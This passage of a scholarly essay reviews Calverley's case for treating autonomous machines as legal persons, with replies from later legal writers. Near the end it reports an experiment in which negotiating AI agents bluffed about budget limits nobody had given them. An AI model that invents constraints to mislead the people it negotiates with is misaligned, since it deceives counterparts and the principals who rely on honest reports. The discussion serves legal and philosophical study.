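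How serious this is depends on why blame affects people's judgments. Malle and Nelson treat the effect as a bias, like tiredness or distraction, that interferes with people's use of a sound concept. Knobe concludes that moral considerations are part of the concept. Knobe and Burra (2006), in *The Folk Concepts of Intention and Intentional Action*, suggest a way around the problem. They report that people seem to ascribe an intention according to what they think was in the agent's mind, and take morality into account only when they say that the agent acted intentionally. A court could therefore ask jurors whether the machine had the intention to take the money, and avoid the word "intentionally".

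Calverley mentions Knobe's finding as a caution. He infers that a natural rights view may be more widespread among ordinary people than positivists suppose, and that designers may have to take morality into account. The inference is weak, because disapproval can affect whether a person calls an act intentional even if that person has no opinion about where rights come from.

### The corporation as a precedent

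Calverley also appeals to corporate law, and in the thesis he describes two traditional explanations of why a corporation is a legal person. Under the fiction theory, a corporation is an artificial thing that the law calls a person because its charter allows it to own property. In *Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), Chief Justice John Marshall relied on English precedent and a grant from George III to conclude that a group of trustees could act as one body and hold land. After the Civil War, American courts had to decide whether corporations could use the Fourteenth Amendment, which protects every "person" against loss of life, liberty or property without due process of law. They decided that "person" covered groups of people. Under this aggregate theory, a corporation is a group of individuals who have come together for a purpose.

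Neither theory gives much support to treating a machine as a legal person. A machine isn't a group of people, and the law could extend a fiction to anything, so the fiction theory gives no particular reason to extend it to machines. Calverley therefore turns to the philosopher Peter French, who argued in 1984 that a corporation is more than a fiction or a collection of employees and shareholders. French held that a corporation can act intentionally, in much the same sense as in folk psychology, and is a moral person. He also required that a moral person be able to change its habits after learning that its past unintentional behaviour caused something bad or good. To meet that requirement, the birthday machine would have to be able to change its habits after learning that it had hurt someone by mistake.

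Thomas Donaldson replied in 1982, after French had begun to defend the idea but before his book appeared, that a corporation has no single, unified intention and that having intentions isn't enough to make something a moral agent. The first objection hardly affects a machine, which could have one set of goals and one process for choosing among them. The second still applies, and Calverley answers it only by saying that it conflicts with most of the animal rights movement. This answer is weak because defenders of animals mostly argue that people can wrong animals, and seldom that animals are responsible for what they do.

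Patricia Werhane's 1985 objection is more directly about machines. She argued that something, such as a computer system, can appear to act intentionally without having real beliefs or desires, and without being free. Calverley accepts the distinction but denies that it is impossible to build a system that really does act intentionally. He also thinks Werhane must assume that beliefs and desires count only if there is some feeling behind them, and he doubts that ordinary people assume this. If a machine's conduct is complex enough, he writes, functional intentionality is "probably enough" to convince them, though he agrees that a thermostat would not convince anyone.

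Calverley finds support in Solum, who suspected that judges and juries would be "rather impatient with the metaphysical argument" that an AI can't really have intentionality. But Calverley cites no study of how people judge machines, and jurors might be impatient with philosophy and still think it obvious that a computer doesn't want anything.

The history of the corporation is also a reason not to give intentionality too much weight. Corporations owned land and went to court long before French argued that they act intentionally, and courts justified their legal status by pointing to their charters and the people behind them. The precedent proves that a legal person needn't be biological, but not that acting intentionally is the basis for legal personhood.

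### Persons and property

A machine starts out as somebody's property, so Calverley looks at how courts dealt with people whom the law treated as property. In Somerset's case (1772), an owner had brought an enslaved man, James Somerset, from America to England. Somerset claimed his freedom, and the owner answered that Somerset was property. According to the thesis, the court had no doubt that Somerset was human. It ruled in his favour because no positive law (law made by people) in England allowed anyone to hold him as a slave.

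The United States Supreme Court ruled the other way in *Dred Scott* (1857). As Calverley tells it, Chief Justice Roger Taney held that the Constitution didn't protect Scott because its drafters hadn't included slaves in the meaning of "person". Nobody denied that Scott was human either. In the lecture, Calverley calls the reasoning in the two cases identical and says that different positive law would probably have changed both results. He infers that lawmakers and courts decide who is a legal person. Since being human didn't guarantee that status, he argues, being nonhuman need not rule it out.

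His account of *Dred Scott* needs correcting. Taney's main question was whether Scott was a citizen who could sue in a federal court, and the Constitution's clauses on slavery refer to enslaved people as "persons". His general point still holds, because Taney denied Scott legal standing without denying that he was human.

Somerset's case fits less well. Lord Mansfield, who decided it, thought slavery so odious that only positive law could support it. Without such a law, a human being was free. Somerset's humanity therefore did matter, because it made freedom the default. A machine, like any manufactured object, is by default the property of whoever made or bought it.

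Slavery also shows that the law can recognize intentional action without granting legal personhood. American courts tried enslaved people for crimes, and so accepted that they acted intentionally, while the law still treated them as property. A legislature could do the same to a machine by making it liable to punishment but giving it no rights.

### The same premise, the opposite conclusion

In *On the legal responsibility of autonomous machines* (2017), the Polish legal philosophers Brożek and Jakubiec also start from the idea that law depends on folk psychology, and conclude that machines can't be legal agents. They accept that a legislature could declare a machine responsible for its actions, but argue that such a rule would remain "law in books" and never become "law in action", because the people living under it wouldn't understand it. To show how much law depends on everyday concepts,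 they imagine a government that replaces "intention" in the criminal code with descriptions of blood pressure in parts of the brain. Nobody could follow that code, even if the science were perfect.

They then describe Mr Y, a likeable man who helps his friends and keeps his dignity when his employer mistreats him. One day his friends learn that he is an android whose algorithms calculate the right response to every social situation. Brożek and Jakubiec believe that most people would then stop sympathising with him, feel no gratitude for his help, and blame him for an injury he caused no more than they would blame a falling stone.

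If this is right, Calverley was wrong to think that functional intentionality would satisfy ordinary people, since Mr Y's behaviour is the same and only his friends' knowledge of what he is has changed. But Brożek and Jakubiec report no experiment with Mr Y, and their example mixes sympathy, which depends on whether he can suffer, with blame, which depends on whether he acts deliberately. His friends might stop feeling sorry for him and still say that he lied to them on purpose. Unlike with a stone, they would certainly go on predicting his behaviour from what he seemed to know and want.

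The psychological evidence is mixed as well. In *The Social and Moral Cognition of Group Agents*, Malle (2010) says that infants identify agents by cues such as a face, self-propelled movement and responsiveness. A robot can have all of these. Brożek and Jakubiec acknowledge that adults readily see intentions even in moving geometrical shapes, but they think the impression is momentary. They also cite research in which children, as they grew older, became less inclined to think of robots as alive.

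They also reject the comparison with corporations, because a corporation always acts through a human being. They say France and Poland convict a corporation only if someone can identify the individual who committed the offence on its behalf, and Germany doesn't prosecute corporations at all. An autonomous machine would have to act in its own right. This is a better objection to Calverley's use of corporate law than Donaldson's or Werhane's, since it grants that corporations are legal persons and explains why people find that easy to accept.

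Brożek and Jakubiec limit their conclusion to the present and allow that people's concepts may change. Lenaerts and Waltermann (2024), in *Folk Concepts and the Effective Regulation of New Technologies*, reply that the law can help to change those concepts, so a poor fit with current opinion doesn't show that a new rule would fail. They cite the French Civil Code of 1804, under which certain convicts suffered "civil death" and lost their marriages and property while still alive. They also cite a 1936 case in which Germany's highest court let a film company cancel a contract with the director Erik Charell because he was Jewish, under a clause that covered illness, death or "a similar reason". Lenaerts and Waltermann argue that Nazi law and public opinion reshaped each other, though they admit that historians still dispute how much of the public's agreement was genuine.

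Their Dutch example points in the other direction. Married women in the Netherlands gained full legal capacity only in 1957, although they had been making contracts for decades and everybody had treated those contracts as valid. Practice changed first and the law followed, much as Brożek and Jakubiec would expect. All the examples also concern human beings, whose ability to act deliberately was never in doubt. They show that people can revise their ideas of who counts in law, but not that a statute could persuade people that a machine acts intentionally.

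Lenaerts and Waltermann say the question is ultimately empirical and don't claim to have settled it. They add that if a law might change how people see machines, lawmakers must also ask whether that change would be good.

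## What Calverley's later work kept and changed

Calverley kept working on the legal status of machines after 2005, and his 2011 thesis keeps both tests, often word for word, along with the example of the friend with the birthday present. But by then he had added a separate argument about moral rights and a theory of what mental states are, and he had given up trying to show that the machine feels anything.

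### Androids and animals

In 2006 Calverley published an article in the journal *Connection Science* on whether android science and animal rights are analogous. He uses "android" to mean a very humanlike robot. Neither of his 2005 tests protects an unfinished machine that might be able to suffer, and the animal rights movement was an obvious place to look for a lower threshold for protection.

In the thesis, Calverley sets out the comparison through a short history of ideas about animals. Descartes thought hitting a dog with a hammer mattered no more than hitting a clock. Kant thought cruelty to animals was wrong only because it makes people more likely to mistreat each other. Bentham thought what mattered was whether animals can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. Peter Singer appealed to their interests, and Tom Regan argued that any animal that is the "subject-of-a-life" has inherent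 value. Regan's conditions for being one include beliefs, desires, memory, a sense of the future, and feelings of pleasure and pain.

None of these arguments requires animals to be responsible for their actions. Calverley says it would be absurd to charge a well-fed cat with something like manslaughter because it killed a mouse for pleasure. He also notes that the movement hasn't made animals legal persons, since cruelty laws restrict what people may do but give animals no rights to assert on their own behalf. He infers that an android at least as complex as an animal could have moral rights, even if it fell well short of legal personhood.

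The analogy between androids and animals has an obvious weak point, because most arguments for animals depend on their physical similarity to people. Steve Torrance, who helped chair the April symposium and also spoke at the November one, credits Calverley in *A Robust View of Machine Ethics* (2005) with noticing that androids and animals differ in important ways. Torrance writes that humanoid robots may soon be closer to people in language and cognition than any animal is, while their electronics remain very different from human physiology. An android might describe its pain fluently because somebody designed it to, while a dog can't describe its pain but has nerves like ours and reacts to injury much as we do.

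Torrance also describes a "Robust Response" to claims about robot rights, which he thinks deserves a hearing but doesn't endorse. On this view, only organisms can feel, and only beings that feel can be moral patients or agents. If that is right, Calverley's analogy fails, and a machine without feeling couldn't be responsible either. Torrance admits that Calverley's own story is a problem for this view. When a software agent steals bank details to buy something for its client, people may be inclined to call the agent responsible in some sense without supposing that it has any welfare of its own. Calverley himself had held the programmer responsible.

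Calverley's lower threshold is also hard to locate. He describes IDA, a program by the computer scientist Stan Franklin, as arguably conscious in the functional sense, since its design included perception, working memory, emotion, deliberation and learning. Yet he says that none of these characteristics entitles IDA to moral consideration. He proposes to find out what else is needed by studying which features lead people to ascribe moral worth to androids, and suggests empathy, language, pain and walking on two legs. He also cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who said he would know he was close to building an intelligent robot when his graduate students felt guilty about turning it off. But the students might feel guilty only because the robot had an appealing face.

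In his conclusion, Calverley falls back on Kant and says that treating an android as a being with value would enhance our own self-worth. That claim doesn't depend on what the android feels. It also doesn't give the android rights, because for Kant we owe the duty to other people.

### One argument from two tests

In April 2005 Calverley based his whole case on autonomy, but by his December 2006 lecture he trusted it less. There he described "person" as a cluster concept that includes intentionality, autonomy, self-awareness and sentience. He agreed with Solum that functional intentionality is probably enough, but found autonomy "more problematic" as "a knockout argument for legal personhood". His caution was justified, since courts don't require strong autonomy of human defendants, but he still needed autonomy to distinguish the birthday machine from the agent on the errand.

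His 2008 article in the journal *AI & Society*, "Imagining a Non-Biological Machine as a Legal Person", combines the two tests in one argument. He says in the acknowledgements that it derives from the 2005 conference papers. He first distinguishes humans, persons and property, then discusses intentionality and then autonomy, and concludes that these two attributes can support the view that a machine could, at least in theory, be a legal person. The article makes this legal argument without citing LaChat or the main writers on animal rights.

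Calverley never settles how the two tests relate. In the thesis he says only that it may not be easy to determine whether the attributes he discusses are necessary and sufficient for legal personhood. He needs to show that having both attributes would be enough for a machine to qualify, so he has to explain why these two matter more than the others in the cluster.

### Mental states as causal roles

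The thesis uses analytic functionalism as its theory of mind for this purpose. On this theory, a mental state is whatever state plays a certain causal role, and we learn what that role is from everyday talk about the mind. Calverley takes the theory mainly from the philosophers David Armstrong and David Lewis, neither of whom he had cited in the 2008 article.

Lewis's method starts from truisms, such as that injury causes pain, pain causes a wish for it to stop, and that wish causes people to pull away. Lewis then replaces the mental words with variables to say that there are states *x* and *y* such that injury causes *x*, *x* causes *y*, and *y* causes pulling away. Pain is whatever state plays the role of *x*. A real definition would need many truisms, and Lewis asked only that most of them be true, so that a few mistakes wouldn't ruin it.

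Such a definition doesn't refer to neurons. An earlier theory identified mental states with brain states, and one of its defenders, Herbert Feigl, couldn't believe that an android would display most characteristics of human behaviour unless it was made of the same proteins as a nervous system. Hilary Putnam replied that different organisms can share a mental state if their states have the same function, which philosophers call multiple realisation. In 2005 Calverley's only answer to Searle was that experiments might one day settle the matter. Functionalism later gave him a reason to think that the material is irrelevant.

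He also had a better answer to critics who said that a computer might seem to have beliefs without having any. If a belief is a state with a certain causal role, then a state in the machine that plays the whole role is a belief. But the role includes relations among internal states as well as outward behaviour, so a machine that looked up every reply in an enormous table might behave perfectly and still have no beliefs. Calverley says that his machine would be more than a look-up table, and that the designer would know its structure because she had programmed it. Designers seldom know the structure of trained systems in this way, so a court might be unable to check whether one satisfied his theory.

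Functionalism of this kind depends on folk psychology, which the philosopher Paul Churchland had argued is false. He expected neuroscientists to discard beliefs and desires as chemists had discarded phlogiston. To avoid this objection, Calverley borrows Stephen Stich and Ian Ravenscroft's distinction between "external" folk psychology, the truisms that people can state, and "internal" folk psychology, whatever in their heads enables them to explain and predict behaviour. The internal kind can't be false if it consists of something like instructions, which are neither true nor false.

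Calverley chooses the internal kind, which he also thinks is closer to how law operates. But Lewis defines pain as the state that makes most of the truisms about pain true, so his definitions need statements that can be true, and instructions can't be. Calverley therefore escapes Churchland's objection by giving up the part of folk psychology on which Lewis built his theory. A better answer might have been that courts will go on using the concepts of belief and desire whatever neuroscience discovers, which is close to what Morse had told the President's Council.

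### The machine need not feel anything

The largest change is that Calverley's argument no longer needed the machine to be conscious. It is easy to miss because he altered only a few words in passages that he otherwise copied. In the AISB paper, he described a machine that wants to be a good friend and asked, "does that not imply phenomenal consciousness?" In the thesis, he asked instead whether it implies "a functionally equivalent characteristic of human action". In 2005 he used "person" for "conscious beings irrespective of species boundaries", but the same sentence in the thesis has "beings" instead of "conscious beings". He still called the friend in the story "a conscious machine".

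In the thesis Calverley adopts the view that the law need not require feeling, which in the lecture he had only attributed to Solum. He acknowledges Frank Jackson's and David Chalmers's arguments that a purely functional account leaves out what experience is like, but replies that for law "it simply may not matter".

He offers little evidence for this beyond common intuition and the long history of courts trying animals and even inanimate objects. Those trials show that a court can follow its procedures with a defendant that feels nothing. They are poor precedents for personhood, because a conviction gave the defendant no rights. Corporations would have been a better example, since they hold rights without feeling anything.

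The change helps the argument. A court can't observe experience, and philosophers show no sign of agreeing about it, so a court might never reach a verdict under a legal test that required it. Calverley also no longer has to defend the doubtful step from second-order desires to feeling. He would instead need to establish how the machine works and what it does.

But this weakens the part of the thesis about morality. Bentham, Singer and Regan all made feeling central, and Calverley borrows their conclusions about animals while setting feeling aside for machines. He could have argued, as a thoroughgoing functionalist could, that pain is a causal role too, and that a machine with the right internal states is therefore in pain. Instead, he argues that the missing feeling makes no difference to law. This grants that feeling may be missing, in which case it may be impossible to be cruel to the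 machine. In the abstract of the thesis he asks for "other indicia of sentience" alongside autonomy and intentionality, so he may not have been entirely comfortable leaving feeling out.

### From no reason to refuse to a reason to grant

In 2011 Calverley concluded that there is no principled reason to deny that a suitable machine can be a legal person. He meant a person under the Fourteenth Amendment, which is a more ambitious claim than that a machine can serve as a trustee. Even if every step of his argument is sound, a legislature could agree that nothing prevents it from recognising machines and still see no point in doing so.

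In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Simon Chesterman (2026), a law professor at the National University of Singapore, writes that legislatures have had two kinds of reason for recognising new legal persons. Instrumental reasons concern convenience, such as being able to sue one company instead of all its shareholders, while inherent reasons concern what an entity deserves. He thinks that most legal systems could make an AI system a legal person, but that none has to and all should refrain for now.

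His instrumental objection is that personhood would help manufacturers at the expense of the people their machines injure. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing. Calverley doesn't discuss this danger, but his texts suggest part of an answer. A legal person can own property, so a legislature could recognise only machines with enough money to pay for the harm they might do. But someone would have to provide that money, and requiring the manufacturer to buy insurance would protect the pedestrian just as well.

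Chesterman would not grant a machine personhood on inherent grounds until it demonstrably experiences the world, feels obligation, and can explain why it acts as well as what it is doing. Calverley's autonomous machine might meet the last condition, since it has a view about which of its desires should move it, but Calverley had stopped arguing for the first. He could reply that courts have sometimes asked for something other than experience. When campaigners sought the release of two captive chimpanzees, Tommy and Kiko, American courts accepted that the animals were intelligent but refused to treat them as persons, on the ground that rights presuppose duties. A machine that could guide its conduct by law would be able to bear duties, and so would meet the requirement that the chimpanzees did not. This argument is an inference from Calverley's account of responsibility. Chesterman reports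 an objection to the courts' reasoning that also applies to it: babies and people in comas have no duties, yet nobody doubts that they are persons.

In *The Phantom Agent* (2026), Gervais and Nay accept much of what Calverley says about intention but raise a different challenge. They argue that legal intent has never been a description of someone's inner life. They cite an American case in which a man said he had agreed to sell his farm only as a joke, and the court held him to what his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed. Courts also attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay conclude that the law can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular purposes, whether or not the system is conscious.

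They support this with two experiments. In the first, an AI agent had to build a working server while the software environment produced repeated failures, such as missing components and corrupted settings. In 50 trials the agent never replaced its goal, even when it gave up, and it rarely repeated a failed command unchanged. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated software licences 100 times. The agents always reached agreement, and they bluffed about budget limits that nobody had given them. Calverley could argue only from an imaginary machine, whereas these agents show some of the persistence and planning from which courts infer intent in human defendants.

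Yet Gervais and Nay use the results to decide which humans should answer for the agents. A company that lets an agent negotiate for it is normally bound by what the agent agrees to, and giving the agent more freedom increases the company's risk. A developer may be reckless if they release a system into a dangerous setting knowing that nobody can fully control how it pursues its goals. Gervais and Nay list Calverley's 2008 article among careful arguments for machine personhood, though they reply in detail only to other writers. Their general answer is that personhood is a "blunt instrument" that brings in rights and moral standing not needed to assign responsibility, and that it would let people shift blame onto something that can't be punished, deterred or shamed.

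Gervais and Nay also use the animal analogy differently. Animals have always pursued goals and adapted to circumstances, and the law has responded by making their owners and keepers liable. Gervais and Nay think the case for human responsibility is stronger with AI, because people design an AI's objectives but not an animal's.

This account deals well with the errand, where somebody gave the agent a task. The birthday present is harder, because Calverley's friend acted on a wish that was never an instruction. Calverley could argue, from what he wrote about strong autonomy, that responsibility should fall on whoever the goal came from, and that once a machine has examined its original desires and changed which of them it acts on, its developer is somewhat like the parent of a grown child. Gervais and Nay could answer that the company chose to release a machine that could rewrite its goals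 and, unlike a parent, sold what it made. That seems right as long as the company profits from the machine or can still control it. It is less convincing if neither is true, and no one has yet had to decide such a case.

Even then, Calverley would have explained only why the machine should bear duties. A legislature might find a reason to give it rights in *Do Androids Dream?*, by another legal scholar, F. Patrick Hubbard (2011). Hubbard argues that an artefact should have a legal right to personhood if it meets three conditions. It must be able to interact with its environment and engage in complex thought and communication; it must have a sense of itself and care about achieving a plan for its own life; and it must be able to live in a community with others on the basis of at least mutual self-interest. A machine with a plan for its life would have something to lose if its owner switched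 it off. Calverley's machine wants to be a good friend, but he never says whether it wants anything for itself.
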